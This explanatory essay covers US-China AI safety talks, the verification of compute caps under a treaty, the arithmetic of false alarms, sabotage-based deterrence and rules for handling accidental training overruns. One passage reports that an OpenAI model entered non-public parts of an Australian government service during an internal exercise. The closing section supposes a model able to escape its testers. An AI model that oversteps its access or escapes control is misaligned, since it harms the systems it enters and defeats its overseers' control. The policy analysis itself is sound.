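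The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". The difference in dates is trivial, and the difference in names may be too, since President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But if American officials came to read the term as covering only the most advanced systems, the two sides could disagree about whether a mistake by an ordinary chatbot calls for a warning.

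Such a mistake may already have come close to causing a clash. The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) retells a CNN report from 18 September. According to CNN, an analyst at US special operations command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship that spring, during the American war with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already on their way to support a boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it didn't know of the matter. The commentary suggests that the story prompted the agreement, but neither government has connected the two, and Bessent and He were already due to meet two days after the story appeared.

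If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have seen American commandos on one of its ships and no sign that a chatbot was responsible. It is unclear whether the new channel would require the United States to explain. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what each side would tell the other. According to Huxiu, the governments also haven't settled who decides whether an incident is serious, and China doesn't want the United States to set the threshold alone.

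Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, says the next talks should decide which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a government that doesn't. The list is sensible, but little of it seems to have been settled by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could misread a technical fault as an attack.

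The channel also depends on someone answering. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. To address this, the governments have separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI dialogue can also bring together the wrong people. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the May 2024 talks in Geneva as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

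It remains unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Five days after the meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as set for November.

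If Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) is right, the leaders agreed on one limit, that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower version that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the other could check its compliance. A commander who approves an attack because a chatbot misidentified a ship has followed the rule, although the result might look like the kind of accident the rule is meant to prevent.

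### What a treaty would limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has drafted a treaty to stop countries from building it. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twenty times the proposed cap.

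Members would also have to register any computing cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice it runs at perhaps 40 per cent of that in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the cap. Anyone who wanted to exceed the cap sooner would need a cluster large enough to require registration.

A cap on computing becomes less effective as methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run at the cap in two years would match one eight times larger today. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban seems necessary for the treaty's purpose, but it is far worse than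 the cap at containing accidents. A company can count the operations it uses, but a scientist may not know that a discovery falls under the ban until after making it.

Under the draft, governments could question each other about suspicious activity and, as a last resort, take "protective actions" to stop a dangerous project, including by force. A government would have to be very sure of its evidence before going that far.

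Some of the evidence could come from the chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The company would later hand over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. Even an honest company's snapshots won't match perfectly, because chips working in parallel add numbers in varying order, which changes how the results are rounded. Inspectors therefore need a tolerance band, a margin within which a mismatch doesn't count as a violation, even when no one has made a mistake.

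In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protections. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but some of the equipment doesn't exist yet and nobody has tested the rest against a determined cheat.

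### False alarms when nobody cheats

Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centres, inspectors check each one every month, and each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly indicating a breach. Those 2,400 checks a year would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms, even if nobody cheated. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 91 per cent. If the first one ended the agreement, the agreement would last five and a half months on average.

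Most alarms would be false even if some countries did cheat. If there were one real breach every five years and the check caught 90 per cent of breaches, inspectors would see an average of 0.18 real alarms a year alongside the 2.4 false ones, and a government that treated each alarm as proof would be wrong about 93 per cent of the time.

Adding a second, independent check with the same error rates, and requiring both to indicate a breach, cuts false alarms to about one every 400 years and still catches 81 per cent of real breaches. Nearly every double alarm would then be real. But independence is hard to achieve. A company might install new software that disrupts both devices, or change how it splits a run between buildings. If the second check repeats the first one's mistake in only a tenth of cases, a double false alarm comes about every four years, and just 40 per cent of double alarms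 are real. This is a good reason for some of the six layers to rely on people, such as whistleblowers, who wouldn't be misled by a software update that disrupts monitoring devices.

These numbers are invented, and a real system might do much better or worse. But no plausible error rate would eliminate the problem, because an AI agreement would need so many checks. By comparison, the nuclear powers had to interpret only a few dozen large explosions a year.

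### Breaches without a seismograph

A nuclear test shakes the ground in other countries, but a satellite photograph can't show outsiders whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Both use the same chips, buildings and electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that need no cooperation from the suspected state, such as satellites and spies, from those that need its permission or specially designed hardware. The first group is better at finding a secret data centre than at working out what a known one is doing. A state accused of breaking a cap could therefore usually clear itself only by letting inspectors in, which even an innocent state might refuse.

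Private companies would do most of the training, and a government can't warn a rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. Under a reporting deadline like California's 15 days, Beijing could learn of an American accident from its own intelligence agencies before Washington did, and would find it hard to believe that Washington didn't know. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who studies AI governance, told Lim and Kok that the lack of private-sector involvement was a major gap in the proposed alert system.

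The models can also break a limit without being told to. OpenAI has disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the same model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, the intrusion would have looked like American espionage, and saying the AI had acted on its own would have sounded like an excuse.

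An agreement could make blame for an accident of this kind depend on whether the company had taken the precautions that both sides required, such as disconnecting the test machines from the internet. Inspectors can check that from records. The leadership's intentions are a much less useful test, because nearly always nobody will have intended the accident. Judging by precautions would also give governments a reason to supervise their companies, since they couldn't escape blame by showing that they knew nothing.

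In *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military vehicles, ships and aircraft, modelled on the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would settle in advance how such machines should behave near another country's forces, so that a commander who meets one knows what to expect. A drone that broke the rules would stand out, and its owner would have to explain it. But autonomy could also make deliberate harassment easier, because a navy could program an unmanned boat to come dangerously close and then blame the software. The proposal would work better if states also had to withdraw the type of machine involved until they had found the fault, because a state that faked an accident would then lose the use of its whole fleet of that type.

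A capability gained by mistake is also hard to eliminate. A company can delete a model, but it can't easily prove that no copy remains, and its researchers will remember what they learned from building it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could restrain each other without a treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A rival could spy on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, then openly attack its power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already roughly exists. To make it more stable, they want states to spell out the steps of escalation, make clear which projects would provoke an attack, and build data centres away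 from cities.

One attraction of sabotage is that it doesn't require anyone to keep a promise, so there is no agreement for an accident to destroy. But accidents matter at least as much here. The milder forms of sabotage would look like ordinary malfunctions, which are very common in large training runs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A victim could easily mistake sabotage for a malfunction and not learn that it had crossed a line. A government could also wrongly blame a rival for an ordinary malfunction. If it did so for one interruption in a thousand, it would make nearly three false accusations a year over a cluster of that size.

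The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States would have to judge how close a rival was to superintelligence from indirect signs such as its chips and electricity use. They could miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation also doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers know roughly what a nuclear attack would do, but nobody knows how much a cyberattack would delay an AI project that could move to other buildings.

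Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence doesn't need perfect observation. That is true, and nuclear deterrence has survived many false alarms. But nuclear powers could mostly wait, because enough of their weapons would survive a first strike for them to retaliate later. MAIM doesn't allow for waiting in the same way, because it depends on stopping the rival before it succeeds. A government that thinks a rival is weeks away from an unbeatable lead has to act on whatever evidence it has. A government could also abuse the scheme by wrecking a competitor's legitimate project and calling the attack enforcement.

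### When fear of falling behind outweighs caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, first circulated in 2013) models how close a race has to be before developers take dangerous risks. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

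Suppose there are two teams, each can see the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can still win if it cuts its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which earns it about *s* − Δ points on average. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It will cut corners when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es* > Δ.

Fear of falling behind therefore outweighs caution when enmity times the leader's safety level exceeds the lead. The leader knows this and limits its safety level to the lead divided by enmity (*s* = Δ/*e*), or to 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

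With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the follower accidentally gains 0.1, perhaps from a training run that went over a cap, the lead shrinks to 0.3. The leader then cuts its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster doubles to 40 per cent, even though neither team has become more reckless or more hostile. If the follower gave up the gain, the leader could return to its earlier safety level.

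An accident that helps the leader has the opposite effect. The leader's lead grows to 0.5, and it can choose to be perfectly safe. This result is not very reassuring, because the model ends after each team makes a single choice, so the follower can't retaliate, steal the new AI model or sabotage it. At high enmity, a real follower might well do all of these. The assumption that only the first team matters is also extreme.

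Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk in their model tends to rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In one case, two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 0.5, again with enmity of 0.5. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the average safety level falls to 1/3, because they often discover that they are nearly level. A warning about an accident should therefore explain what went wrong and how the sender has contained it, but leave out how well the AI system performs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and the finding gives some support to this.

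The United States and China are probably close enough in AI for these effects to matter. Huxiu cites a Stanford report that put the best American chatbot 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on a chess-style rating scale, which means people comparing their answers would prefer the American one about 56 per cent of the time. Such comparisons may understate the gap on harder work, but even on wider measures most observers see China as only slightly behind.

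The length of the race also matters. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) modelled developers who could work safely, work faster and unsafely, or stay safe only as long as the others did. When someone could win within a short time, developers who ignored safety tended to come out ahead, sometimes harming society enough to justify regulation. Conditional restraint was more likely to work in a longer race, because a developer that cut corners had time to suffer setbacks and lose its partners' cooperation. The same reasoning applies to forgiving an accident. Rivals who expect to compete for decades have time to see whether a breach happens again, which they wouldn't have if they expected someone to win next year.

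### A training run 8 per cent over the cap

Suppose countries A and B have both capped training runs at 10²⁴ operations. A company in A plans a run that will use 97 per cent of the cap. But the team running the last stage of training keeps its own count, and nobody adds the two together. That stage uses another 11 per cent of the cap, and the company discovers after the run that it has reached 108 per cent.

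The overrun is small by recent standards. Epoch AI found that the computing used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, it grew 8 per cent in less than three weeks. An outside observer might not notice the overrun. If B can estimate A's runs from electricity use to within 20 per cent either way, a legal run at the cap has about a one in five chance of appearing at least 8 per cent over the cap.

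Under a strict rule, any run above the cap releases the other side from its own promise. The company's managers therefore know that an honest report could end the agreement and anger their government. If they keep quiet and an employee tells B four months later, B's government has evidence of a breach and of an attempt to hide it, which together look like a deliberate violation. It declares itself free of the cap, its companies begin larger runs, and A's companies demand permission to keep up. Both countries lose a limit they wanted over about three weeks' progress.

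A slightly gentler rule would let B match whatever A has done, but repeated mistakes would then keep raising the level each side aims for. Suppose B aims for 108 per cent of the cap and overshoots by another 8 per cent, then A matches B and overshoots by 8 per cent again, and so on. The ninth overrun would take them to twice the original cap.

A tolerant rule would first require the company to stop using the model and tell its government, which would then have 72 hours to tell B. Horowitz and Scharre suggested agreed procedures for explaining an accident, and the deadline would answer Yuyuan Tantian's question of how soon a government must report. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts and an agreed classification of incidents would help both sides establish the facts early in a crisis. Here the government would put the overrun in a low category in its notice,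 because the model is still inside the company and has passed its safety tests.

Inspectors from both countries then hold a joint inquiry. They compare the two teams' counts with the snapshots saved by the chips, as Shavit proposed, and repeat a few stretches of the run to look for the uncounted stage and for signs that someone left it out on purpose. The American-Soviet commission in Geneva handled similar questions, though without access to the other side's sites. The company has to leave the model alone during the inquiry, because otherwise a slow investigation would increase its advantage.

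The company then gives up its gain by going back to a copy of the model saved before the run crossed the cap and deleting the later ones. Because B can't be sure that the company deleted every copy, A also deducts 8 points from the company's next run, limiting it to 92 per cent of the cap. B can check that limit with the equipment it uses for its other checks. As under contrite tit for tat, the offender accepts a penalty and B doesn't need to guess at its motives. A company that had planned the overrun would end up worse off than if it had obeyed the cap.

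The response grows harsher if the breach happens again or the company hides it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recommended this approach in *Governing the Commons* (1990), after studying villages that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation water for generations. The lasting arrangements usually punished a first offence lightly and repeated ones more heavily. Countries would need a similar scale, because even a careful country will have more than one accident in some years. If A's companies carry out 30 runs near the cap each year and 2 per cent of them exceed it by mistake, A will have two or more overruns in about one year in eight. A second overrun should therefore lead to closer inspection, and other countries should withdraw only after a pattern that accidents can't plausibly explain.

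The penalty for hiding a breach has to be much larger than the penalty for admitting it, and how much larger depends on the monitoring. A company that confesses gives up its 8 points and loses another 8 from its next run. A company that says nothing keeps its 8 points unless inspectors find out, in which case it loses them and receives a heavier penalty. Confessing is the better choice only when that heavier penalty exceeds the figures below.

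| Chance that inspectors find a hidden overrun | Deduction needed to make confession worthwhile |
|---|---|
| **80%** | 12% of the cap |
| **50%** | 24% |
| **30%** | 45% |
| **10%** | 152% |

With good monitoring, a modest deduction is enough to make a purely selfish company confess an overrun. If inspectors would find only one hidden overrun in ten, even cancelling the company's next run would not be enough. Tolerance therefore can't substitute for verification, although advocates of a first agreement may be tempted to use it that way because verification is so difficult.

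### How a cheat could use the tolerant rule

A dishonest party could exploit each part of the tolerant rule. A government could delay using the notice procedure to report a breach until it had got what it wanted. The deduction from the next run reduces this temptation, but it can't undo what the company's researchers learned from the oversized model. A government could also send its rival so many trivial warnings that a serious one went unnoticed. An agreed list of categories would make that harder, since the sender would have to misclassify a serious incident to hide it among the others.

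A joint inquiry lets foreign experts into a leading company, which gives them an opportunity to spy. American agencies already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) shows how carefully Bessent has separated shared testing methods and alerts from the competition. The accused country could cite trade secrets to delay inspectors, while the accuser could keep inventing suspicions to justify more inspections. Baker and colleagues want equipment that can verify how a company used its chips without exposing the model. Until that equipment exists, inspectors from a neutral country might be the best compromise. A fixed deadline of, say, 30 days would discourage stalling.

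Graded penalties encourage a rival to take many small steps, each too minor to justify a strong response, which Schelling called "salami tactics". A country with 30 companies could let a different one overrun every few months and present each breach as a first offence. Counting overruns by country rather than by company prevents this, but it also penalises careful companies for the overruns of careless ones. The careful companies might then press the government to supervise the others better.

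The side that suffered the breach can abuse the strict rule. If B already wants to build larger models, A's honest report gives B a lawful way out and lets it blame A. A tolerant rule makes this harder because B would first have to take part in an inquiry and publish its reasons for rejecting the result. It wouldn't stop a government determined to leave, since any country can withdraw from a treaty.

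Some overruns should fall outside the tolerance band however small they are. Suppose the model at 108 per cent could do a whole research team's work, or escape from its testers. The extra 8 per cent would then matter far more than three weeks' ordinary progress, and A could gain a decisive lead during a 30-day inquiry. A rule based on what the model can do could require A to shut it down within hours, with inspectors from B present, and let B suspend its own cap if A refused. The rule would also cover a run that stayed under the cap but unexpectedly produced such a model, which a limit on computing alone would permit.
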